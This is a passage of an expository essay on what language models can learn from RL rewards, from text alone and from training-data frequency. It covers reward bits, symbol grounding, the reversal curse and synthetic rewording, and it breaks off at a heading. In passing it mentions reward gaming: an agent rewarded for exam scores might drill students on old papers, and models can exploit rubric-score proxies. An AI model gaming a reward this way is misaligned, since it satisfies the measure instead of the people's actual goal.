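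### How many bits a reward carries

If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail reward carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a success rate of one half, this is exactly 1 bit. At 1 in 128 it is about 0.07 bits, because a success would be worth 7 bits but almost never happens, and each failure is worth only about 0.01. Text that stated the right answer would supply the 7 bits every time. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a related quantity, p(1 − p), to decide which problems deserve more rollouts, and it too peaks at one half.

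*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that reinforcement learning absorbs about a thousandth as much information per token as supervised learning when rollouts are thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek's main run on its base model used 5.3 million rollouts. At one bit each, that is about two-thirds of a megabyte.

Their experiments support the idea that this kind of learning needs little storage. They used a method called LoRA to train a small add-on to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. The training used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards could carry at most about 320,000 bits. An add-on with 3 million parameters learned as well as full training did.

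The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), put the gap at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. He estimates that late in pre-training, each token offers a model about 3 bits of information it could not predict. Long mathematical reasoning yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and a task that takes an agent a million tokens yields less than 1 bit in total. These figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and Ord notes that partial credit would raise them.

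In a separate analysis of OpenAI's benchmark results, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that this comparison rests on little data and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so the estimate is much less certain than the arithmetic about bits.

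### Why a few bits can be enough

If rewards carry so little information, it is puzzling that reinforcement learning works at all, and that it sometimes produces large gains within ten training steps. Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of the information in pre-training concerns matters irrelevant to any given task, such as a writer's exact choice of words, while the reward concerns only success. Millidge calls the argument speculative, but notes in its support that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well in practice than reinforcement learning, even though it gives the model an error signal at every token.

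In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a useful change to a model can be. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, by adjusting only 13 numbers, which controlled fixed changes throughout the network. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on a set of school-level word problems from 76% to 91%, while training it to imitate worked solutions with the same 13 numbers raised accuracy only to 83%. The paper also lists the untrained model at 88%, based on other researchers' evaluation, so much of the 15-point gain may depend on how the test was set up, perhaps on the format of the answers. The improvement was clearer on harder problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 30% to 54.5%.

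However, researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) report that reinforcement learning often gives poor results when only a few parameters can change, because the reward is sparse. They instead trained a larger teacher model, then compressed what it had learned into a student model whose changes take up a few kilobytes. So the final change can be tiny even when finding it requires a larger model.

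The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is enough to store 24 birthdays at about 8.5 bits each. That is not enough to store an arithmetic textbook, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed to solve the problems. The training changed which of its abilities it used and how reliably it used them.

A few bits of reward can still lead to a large discovery if the model computes the rest. Suppose one rollout in a million contains a valid proof thousands of steps long. The checker's acceptance provides only about 20 bits, but the update then raises the probability of every step in the proof. The model's own computation produced the steps, and the checker only had to identify them. A model cannot compute a person's birthday, so the reward has to supply all the information. This is the main reason to expect RLVR to be much better at adding skills and derivable truths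 than at adding contingent facts.

The same reasoning implies that the method has limits. AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn a single game. Each result carried no more than 1.6 bits, so the rewards alone supplied at most about 70 million bits. Millidge argues that a language model could never learn English this way, and that reinforcement learning works only when the skill is already close to what the model can do. A model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail, so developers first use mid-training to raise the success rate. These limits don't rule out long chains of small improvements, each making the next problem solvable.

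Ord and Millidge also agree that the gains should be narrow. Pre-training on a novel teaches a model a little about everything in the novel, while a reward for correct proofs teaches it about proofs. Ord predicted in 2025 that models would show fewer unexpected abilities as developers relied more on reinforcement learning.

### Subjects without a reliable checker

The most serious objection to the view is that most subjects have no checker that is both reliable and easy to run. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated work by agents as examples. Several results may be good, and their quality may depend on what somebody wanted or on what happens much later.

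Silver and Sutton answer that the world is full of things to measure, such as costs, sales, exam results and hunger. They propose a neural network that combines these measurements into a reward based on a user's goal, and adjusts the combination when the user is unhappy. This would extend reinforcement learning to many practical tasks, but it would not make the measurements faster. A pass/fail verdict on a month-long project would still supply at most one bit of information a month. Another problem is that an agent rewarded for a student's exam score may learn to drill the student on old exam papers.

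One way to avoid the wait is to use a rubric, a list of criteria written by a person or a model, such as whether a medical answer mentions an important side effect. A second language model scores each response against the list, which extends automatic grading to essays and advice. A rubric can pass on facts, as an answer key does, but it cannot settle a question that neither its author nor the judging model can answer. It also requires judging responses before seeing their consequences, which Silver and Sutton wanted to avoid. Yang and colleagues describe rubric scores as proxies, and warn that models can exploit them more easily as the feedback depends less on independent evidence.

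Other researchers have computed rewards from the model's own output, without outside judgement. The data-processing inequality implies that such a reward cannot add information about the world, but it may still help the model find truths that can be derived from what it already knows. For example, a majority-vote reward treats the model's most common answer as correct. Like averaging chess players' moves, this works only when the errors differ from one another.

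*SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the shape of the reasoning and never checks the answer. The program groups similar steps in each rollout, draws a network of the transitions between groups, and gives a high score when neighbouring groups connect closely and no group is far from any other. On four mathematics tests, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 64.5% to 72.2%. Training with an answer key reached 71.7%, and majority voting reached 71.1%. Since rewards with and without correct answers produced such similar gains, the most likely explanation is that all of them mostly bring out ability the model already has.

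Wang and colleagues also trained on open-ended tasks such as writing and planning, and report average gains of 30% to 35% on WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. That is substantial for a method without a verifier. But language models grade the answers on WildBench, so the gain shows that these judges preferred the new answers, perhaps partly because the prose was well organised.

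Results across several models are less encouraging. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) compared small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Rewarding a model for its own certainty eventually made performance collapse in every setting. Majority voting gave lasting gains only to Qwen models with extra pre-training on mathematics. Another Qwen model improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it learned to always agree with itself by giving the same answer every time.

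Training with an imperfect answer key worked much better than training with none. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the stored answers with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers corrupted, while Llama models got worse when 50% were corrupted. The Llama models often gave correct answers that their reasoning did not support, which suggests they were memorising the training problems.

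Rahman and colleagues then continued pre-training a small Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. The model then improved even with majority voting, with 70% of the answer key wrong, or with only eight training problems. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect, even after the same extra pre-training, except for modest gains when the answer key was noisy.

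## The view that knowledge missing from text needs images, sound or action

A model can learn from a checker whether its program runs or its proof is valid, but not what velvet looks like at dusk. Much of what people know may be of that kind. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* gives the example of driving a car. Learners find out how hard to brake by braking, and few write it down. On this view, a model will lack such knowledge until developers give it images, sound or some way to act. Some supporters go further and hold that a model trained on text does not understand even the words it produces.

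### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument for the stronger claim comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, start by defining form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that somebody can use e to communicate. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. The intent concerns something outside language, so a person who says "Open the window!" wants something to happen to a window.

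In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict how B will answer A, and it notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

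O manages small talk well, because these messages mostly keep A company and only have to be coherent. A then invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks how it went. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. But B used to write "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so O sends the same reply, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs B for a way to turn them into a weapon. O has no idea what A is talking about and cannot help, so A would now discover the deception if there were enough time.

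Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn ...". They mean this to apply to any system that learns only by predicting text, such as a text-only base model, whatever its design and however much text it gets. They do not extend it to systems that also learn from photographs, from records of people interacting, or from texts in which people have marked how one sentence relates to another, so their argument leaves open what a chatbot trained on images might learn. They accept that language models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning.

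Bender and Koller offer two smaller thought experiments that make the claim easier to test. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing what any program does, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call these tests ridiculous, and intend them to be, because the training data lacks what the model would need.

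The Java example is the weaker of the two. Real code comes with unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede this, but say a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret the tests. Next-token prediction seems to make that unnecessary, since a model that can compute the program's output will better predict the number written in the test.

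In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, A is chased by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. O, an octopus who intercepts the message, had read only two people's messages, whereas a large language model has read survival guides. The reply A needs is text, and a model could get it right from other people's written advice without ever having seen a stick. Bender and Koller put the question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" This poor answer is weak evidence of a limit in principle, because GPT-2 was a small early model.

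"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) imagines a model trained on English text and on unlabelled photos, with nothing linking the two. The model is then shown a photo and asked how many dogs in it are jumping. This example is hard to dismiss, because a model that has never seen a picture with a caption would have to discover for itself which pictures go with which words.

### A dictionary with no way out

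The octopus story builds on an older puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown symbols, so the reader never learns what any of them means. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and their experience of the world, as scholars do when they decipher ancient scripts. Harnad thought it impossible for a reader with no first language, and a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. He proposed tying some elementary words to the senses, for example through learned detectors for the features that distinguish horses from donkeys. Other words can then build on these, so a person who can recognise horses and stripes could recognise a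 zebra from a one-line description.

Harnad's original target was the rule-based AI of the time. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his proposed solution combined such programs with neural networks, so it is not obvious that the problem applies to a system that is entirely a neural network. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad argues that it does, because a language model has only indirect grounding, through descriptions by people whose own words connect to what they see and do. He insists that such a model does not understand, but admits that what it can do surprises him and says that nobody can yet explain it.

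### How many bytes a child sees

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the case with arithmetic. On a slide for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) compared the text that trains a language model with what a four-year-old has seen:

Text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes

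Yann LeCun estimates that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, but that a child takes in more than 50 times as much data in its first four years. He infers that people get most of their knowledge by watching and interacting with the world, and that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs have changed a lot since. In July 2026 LeCun put both totals at about 10¹⁴ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. In a version from that November, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he counts 20 to 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, or 60 to 90 trillion bytes. He also assumes that the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes a second instead of 20, which gives the child about 115 trillion bytes. The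 child's total was once fifty times larger than the text total, but the two are now roughly equal, mainly because the assumed capacity of the optic nerve fell tenfold. LeCun draws the same conclusion from the old and new figures, which suggests that it never depended much on them.

Bytes are also a poor measure of what anyone can learn. A camera pointed at a blank wall for 16,000 hours could record 10¹⁵ bytes too. Most of what reaches the eye barely changes from one moment to the next, so a compressed record would be far smaller. Finzi and colleagues made the same point in general terms with epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure. A child born blind receives none of the bytes LeCun counted but can still grow up with human-level intelligence.

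In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman objects that language is already highly compressed. LeCun grants that it may therefore contain more information, but argues that a system that learns by prediction needs redundancy, because repetition reveals structure. He is partly right, since no learner can predict data in which nothing depends on anything else. But his argument now depends on what kind of structure the data has, which counting bytes doesn't measure.

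LeCun's examples are more convincing than the calculation. People can imagine how a water bottle would look after a quarter turn without using words. A language model might plan a trip from New York to Paris, down to hailing a taxi, but nobody has written out the muscle movements needed to get up from a chair.

Counting words instead of bytes reverses the comparison. *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, a rate it calls far too high, would have heard about 105 million words by the age of four. LeCun's slide puts the model's text at 7.5 trillion words, about 70,000 times as many. Children's senses may make up the difference, or the human brain may learn more from each word, perhaps because evolution prepared it to. Neither count is enough to distinguish between these explanations.

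Like Silver and Sutton, LeCun wants AI systems to build world models by acting and observing the results. Zahavy's proposal to let models act in simulated worlds has a similar aim. In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how babies learn about gravity. At around eight months, a baby in a high chair will throw one toy after another on the floor and watch each one fall. By ten months, babies expect things to fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them. Text and video mostly record what did happen, so a learner who can choose what to drop can more easily find out what would happen otherwise.

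Bender and Koller cite some evidence that watching is not enough, at least for language. Babies in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. If machines were like babies in this respect, adding much more video would help less than LeCun's arithmetic implies. That comparison is doubtful, since language models have already learned far more language from passive exposure than any baby could.

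Comparing trained models would test LeCun's claim more directly. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero made such a comparison in October, and that their small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. How much this supports LeCun depends on what counts as a better picture, because a test built around physical scenes would favour a model trained on them.

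### What writers leave in the text

People who write about velvet have usually seen and touched it, and they write that it is soft, shows finger marks, and looks darker when brushed one way than the other. In terms of the data-processing inequality, text is a channel from the visible world to the model, though a narrow one. Experiments on colour and sensory ratings measure how much information reaches the model this way. There is also a philosophical argument that text can give a model's words meaning.

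Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the octopus story's assumption that what a word refers to determines what it means. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning, and "unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns. They think meaning comes largely from a concept's role, or how it relates to other concepts. Nobody has seen a prime number, but someone who knows how primes relate to division and to other whole numbers knows what the term means. Text is full of such relations, and they conclude that language models have probably captured some important aspects of meaning, though imperfectly.

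Learning a term's meaning from its relations to other terms works well for "prime number" but less well for "velvet". A learner might know exactly how every fabric word relates to the others and still be unable to say which one names a piece of cloth on a table.

An experiment in *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics* (Louwerse, 2026) suggests how much outside help a learner would need to make such a connection. It used 15 very pleasant English words, such as "hug", and 15 very unpleasant ones, such as "maggot". A learner who knows nothing else can only guess whether a given word is pleasant, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. Word vectors computed from text place words with similar contexts close together, so the pleasant words mostly sit near one another, but the vectors do not show which group is the pleasant one. Louwerse then supplied the right answer for a few randomly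 chosen words and gave each remaining word the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. With three answers supplied, and small hints from each word's frequency and first sound, the average uncertainty fell to 0.42 bits, compared with 0.90 bits for the three answers alone.

The test was easy because the words were extreme and only had to be classed as pleasant or unpleasant. A fabric's look has many more dimensions. Still, the result suggests a compromise between Harnad's view and that of Piantadosi and Hill, in which text supplies most of the structure and a few links to the world fix its orientation. Harnad's own solution also required only some words to be linked directly to the senses.

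Another reply is that reference matters but doesn't require the speaker to have had contact with the thing. People who never met the mathematician Giuseppe Peano can refer to him because they learned his name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may refer in the same way, because its training text has the right kind of history, even if the model has no access to that history. If they are right, "velvet" in a model's output refers to velvet even though the model could not pick out the cloth, so the ability to refer to something is very little evidence of perceptual knowledge of it.

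In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues that a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything, is possible in principle, though there would be significant limits on what it could think about. It could do mathematics, for instance, but it would have no idea how red looks. Chalmers also discusses a similar case from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who imagined a woman called Zoe who has thoughts but no sensory experiences. Zoe is not quite a pure thinker, because she had sensory experiences in the past and her brain can still process information from the senses.

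Chalmers holds that a pure thinker's thoughts get their content from the inferences that connect them. Piantadosi and Hill's view is similar, but they offer conceptual role as an alternative to reference and truth, while Chalmers thinks a pure thinker's thoughts could be true or false like anyone else's. Some philosophers would deny that such a being thinks at all, because they believe a thought's content depends on the thinker's connections to its surroundings.

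Chalmers uses the argument to rebut the claim that language models cannot think because they lack senses, but he does not claim that they do think. The argument fits well with the distinction between truths that can be derived and knowledge that comes from perception.

### Do text and pictures lead to the same place?

If text carries enough traces of the visible world, a model trained on text and a model trained on pictures might end up organising things in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this is happening. They took about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared the resulting vectors. The two kinds of vector have different lengths and unrelated axes, so a direct comparison would make no sense. The researchers compared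 neighbours instead:

similarity = average over all pairs i of |Nᵢ(picture) ∩ Nᵢ(caption)| / k

Nᵢ(picture) is the set of k pictures whose vectors are closest to that of picture i, and Nᵢ(caption) is the set of k captions whose vectors are closest to that of caption i. If k is 10, and three of the ten pictures nearest to a beach photograph have captions that are also among the ten nearest to its caption, the photograph and its caption score 0.3.

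Larger and more capable language models agreed better with the vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that all these models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and they name it after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. In their simplified mathematical account, the shared model reflects how often events occur together, compared with chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

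If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of hours, and both occur in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance (0.005/0.0001). This pattern should appear in a diary as well as in a video.

The highest similarity between language and vision models was about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With ten neighbours among a thousand items, chance alone would give about 0.01, so the models agree well above chance but far from completely. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a genuine difference. They also acknowledge that text and images may each carry information the other cannot fully convey, such as what it is like to see a total solar eclipse, or the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech".

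Later tests have weakened the hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that bigger networks tend to get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs to measure how much similarity arises by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of the vectors then showed little convergence, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the neighbour measure. So text-trained and picture-trained models partly agree on which things are similar, but there is little evidence that they represent the world with the same overall structure.

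Philosophers have also questioned what it means that models trained on different kinds of data become alike. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that they do, but argues that the pattern of events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot settle what a representation is about. For example, a pattern of activity that occurs in response to horses, and also to cows seen on a dark night, might stand for horses and sometimes be wrong, or stand for either animal and always be right.

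The choice of data also matters, because whoever wrote each caption was looking at the picture and mentioned whatever seemed worth mentioning. Agreement between captions and pictures therefore shows that captions carry some visual information, which nobody disputes, but it is little evidence about details that no caption mentions, such as the sheen. The agreement is relevant to Bender and Koller's example of the jumping dogs, because if words and pictures have similar neighbours, a model could in principle match the two collections by their structure, without labelled photographs. However, an overlap of 0.16 suggests that it would make many mistakes.

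### Meaning something and getting it right

People debating this view often conflate whether a text-only model means anything by its words with whether it correctly answers questions about looks, sounds and textures.

In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The answer depends on the theory of meaning. The same model, giving the same answers, could mean something by "velvet" according to Mandelkern and Linzen and nothing according to Bender and Koller. Bender and Koller also discuss systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without example translations. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, it might follow that accurate translation does not require understanding.

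Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that the question is more empirical than this view suggests, and that researchers should examine models' internal representations before deciding it. Such work can show whether a model has the internal structure that a particular theory of meaning requires, but not which theory is correct.

Experiments can settle the second question. People can say whether velvet looks darker at dusk than at noon, or which of two greens is closer to a third. Researchers can ask a model trained only on text the same questions, score its answers against what people see, and then check whether training on pictures improves the answers.

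## How the training text decides which facts a model holds

A text-only model may not learn a stranger's birthday even when the training text states it. A sentence that appears once among trillions of tokens changes the parameters only slightly, and later training can undo the change. The contingent facts a model holds therefore depend heavily on how often people wrote them down and in what form.

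### Common facts and rare ones

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used trivia questions to measure how a fact's frequency in the training text affects whether a model can recall it. They used software to find the people, places and things named in five large training datasets, then counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

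Counting names is a crude method. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, because people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of what the models did.

To test whether relevant documents cause a model to answer better, Kandpal and colleagues first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web dataset. They grouped questions by number of relevant documents and picked 100 from each group. Then they removed every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the dataset, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally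 had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong.

Newer models show the same pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored from 0 to 1 how accurate and relevant the references were. To estimate how common a topic is in training text, they counted the works about it in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. For 16 models of known size, the scores roughly followed

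score = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.58 for climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 for school dropout prevention in rural areas, the subject of 32. Making the model ten times larger raises the score as much as making the topic about 1,600 times as common.

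Model size and frequency in the training text together explain about 60% of the variation in the scores. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models can recall more obscure work. The papers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

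The evidence on newer models is weaker than the retraining experiment in one respect. Smith and colleagues had no access to any model's training data, so they found a correlation with a stand-in for frequency. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 32 models on little-known facts, has the same limitation. *LMEnt* (2025) followed models through pre-training on a known dataset and found that frequency alone does not explain which facts they learn and forget. When a fact first appears in training may also matter, and so may how the text refers to the person the fact is about.

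Making models larger has not removed the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model that Smith and colleagues tested at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. According to their formula, a model would need roughly 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated that models would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare trivia. Both figures are long extrapolations from different tasks, and I would not put much weight on either. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), also reports that scaling has raised average performance while failures on rare facts persist.

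### How much a model can store

One possible explanation is that the models have no room for more facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) represented facts as triples, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and trained models on controlled sets of them. Since they knew how many bits each set contained, they could calculate how many the trained model had stored. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters can therefore hold about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. At 8.5 bits per birthday, it could store 1.6 billion birthdays, not counting the bits needed for the names.

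Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) later estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can only memorise them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

On either figure, a large model can fail to learn a birthday even though it has room for it. But the estimate of 2 bits comes from models trained on each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about half as much. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that storage kept growing with repetition and levelled off only after about 1,000 passes over the data. Developers usually train a model on most of its text only a few times, so a fact is repeated 1,000 times only if hundreds of documents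 state it.

The text around a fact also affects whether a model stores it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model stores considerably more facts when each document begins with the name of the website it came from, such as wikipedia.org. The model can then learn which sites are rich in facts and devote its capacity to those.

### Why one wording is not enough

A model trained on a fact repeated in the same words often memorises the sentence without learning the fact. In an earlier part of the same series, *Knowledge Storage and Extraction* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a short biography with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a model on the biographies, taught it to answer questions about half of the people, and then asked it about the other half. When each person had a single biography, the model had memorised the text but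 answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. When each person had five versions, with different wording and sentence order, it answered more than 95% correctly.

If a biography always gives the birthday first and the employer last, the model can predict the employer from all the preceding sentences without connecting it to the person's name. A question that contains only the name then fails to produce the answer. Varied versions of the biography make the name the only reliable cue. A model may therefore store some facts in its parameters but be unable to answer questions about them, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can make these facts accessible.

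The benefit also extends to other people. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies for only some of the people, whom they called celebrities, the model became much better at answering questions about the others, who still had one each. It had apparently learned a better way to store biographies in general.

### The reversal curse

A model can also learn a fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented statements, such as "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*." The models could then say what Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they gave his name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

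The sentence about Hawthorne contains enough information for a reader to answer both questions, and a model can do the same when the sentence is in its prompt. Training is different because the sentence puts the name before the title, and the model learns by predicting the next token. This makes the title more probable after the name, but no step makes the name more probable after the title.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation. It used controlled sets of relations to separate two possible causes, and found that the failures come from word order rather than from a failure to learn that relations have inverses. When the training data included both orders, accuracy became nearly identical in both directions. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, are less prone to the problem, and *A Theoretical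 Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines why. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for ordinary models that write from left to right.

The reversal curse is now best seen as a defect of training in one direction, which developers can reduce. It probably matters most for rare facts, because people have usually written about famous ones in both directions. A model should not reverse every statement, since most dogs are not spaniels even though every spaniel is a dog.

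### Facts that no document states

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn a fact that its training text never states. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on many statements of the distance between a known city and a place called only City 50337. No statement gave the place's name, its country or more than one distance. Three distances are enough in principle to identify the place, since a city about 880 kilometres from Berlin, 1,050 from Madrid and 1,100 from Rome has to be near Paris. The fine-tuned model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, and could answer questions about the country it was in or what people ate there. It did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the training statements again.

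In another of their experiments, each training document recorded one toss of a coin, and the model could then say whether the coin was biased. In a third, a model trained on pairs of inputs and outputs from an unnamed function could write the function's definition. The ability was unreliable, especially with smaller models and complicated structures. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, found a similar result in a model trained to pick the riskier of two options. The model described itself as a risk-taker, although no training example had mentioned risk-taking.

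Models fail at other inferences. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The models did no better than chance when asked where the person's spouse was born, unless they could write out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues' models also did much better at combining facts like these when they could write out that step.

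The difference probably comes from what the training rewards. Treating City 50337 as Paris makes every distance statement easier to predict, so training on each one pushes the parameters toward that conclusion. Joining the two facts in advance doesn't make the documents about spouses and birthplaces any easier to predict. On this reading, a model learns an unstated fact in pre-training when the fact helps to predict a lot of text, and tends to have to work out other unstated facts when somebody asks about them.

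### What rewording can and cannot add

Since variety helps so much, developers can have one model rewrite documents many times and then train another on the results. This synthetic data is most useful where natural text is scarce. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that models with 163 million parameters could not reliably learn rare facts from natural text alone. The researchers had to mix in synthetic text to study how models learn to compare things like the areas of countries.

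In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and stories containing about 1.3 million tokens. They had GPT-4 write about the connections between the people and things in each one, which produced 455 million tokens. After training on this material, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 56% of multiple-choice questions about the originals without access to them, up from 39%. Training on the original documents alone did not help.

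That is a large gain from text that contains no new reporting. The rewriting makes existing facts easier to learn because it words them in many ways, states them in both directions, and spells out what follows when two of them are combined. These are the areas where ordinary pre-training falls short.

Rewriting a text cannot supply facts missing from it, as the data-processing inequality implies. If an obituary says only that a woman was born in March and a model's paraphrase gives the date as 12 March, the model either learned the day from its own training text, which is then another source, or made it up. Further rewriting would teach an invented date as thoroughly as a real one.

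### Why a base model gets some birthdays wrong

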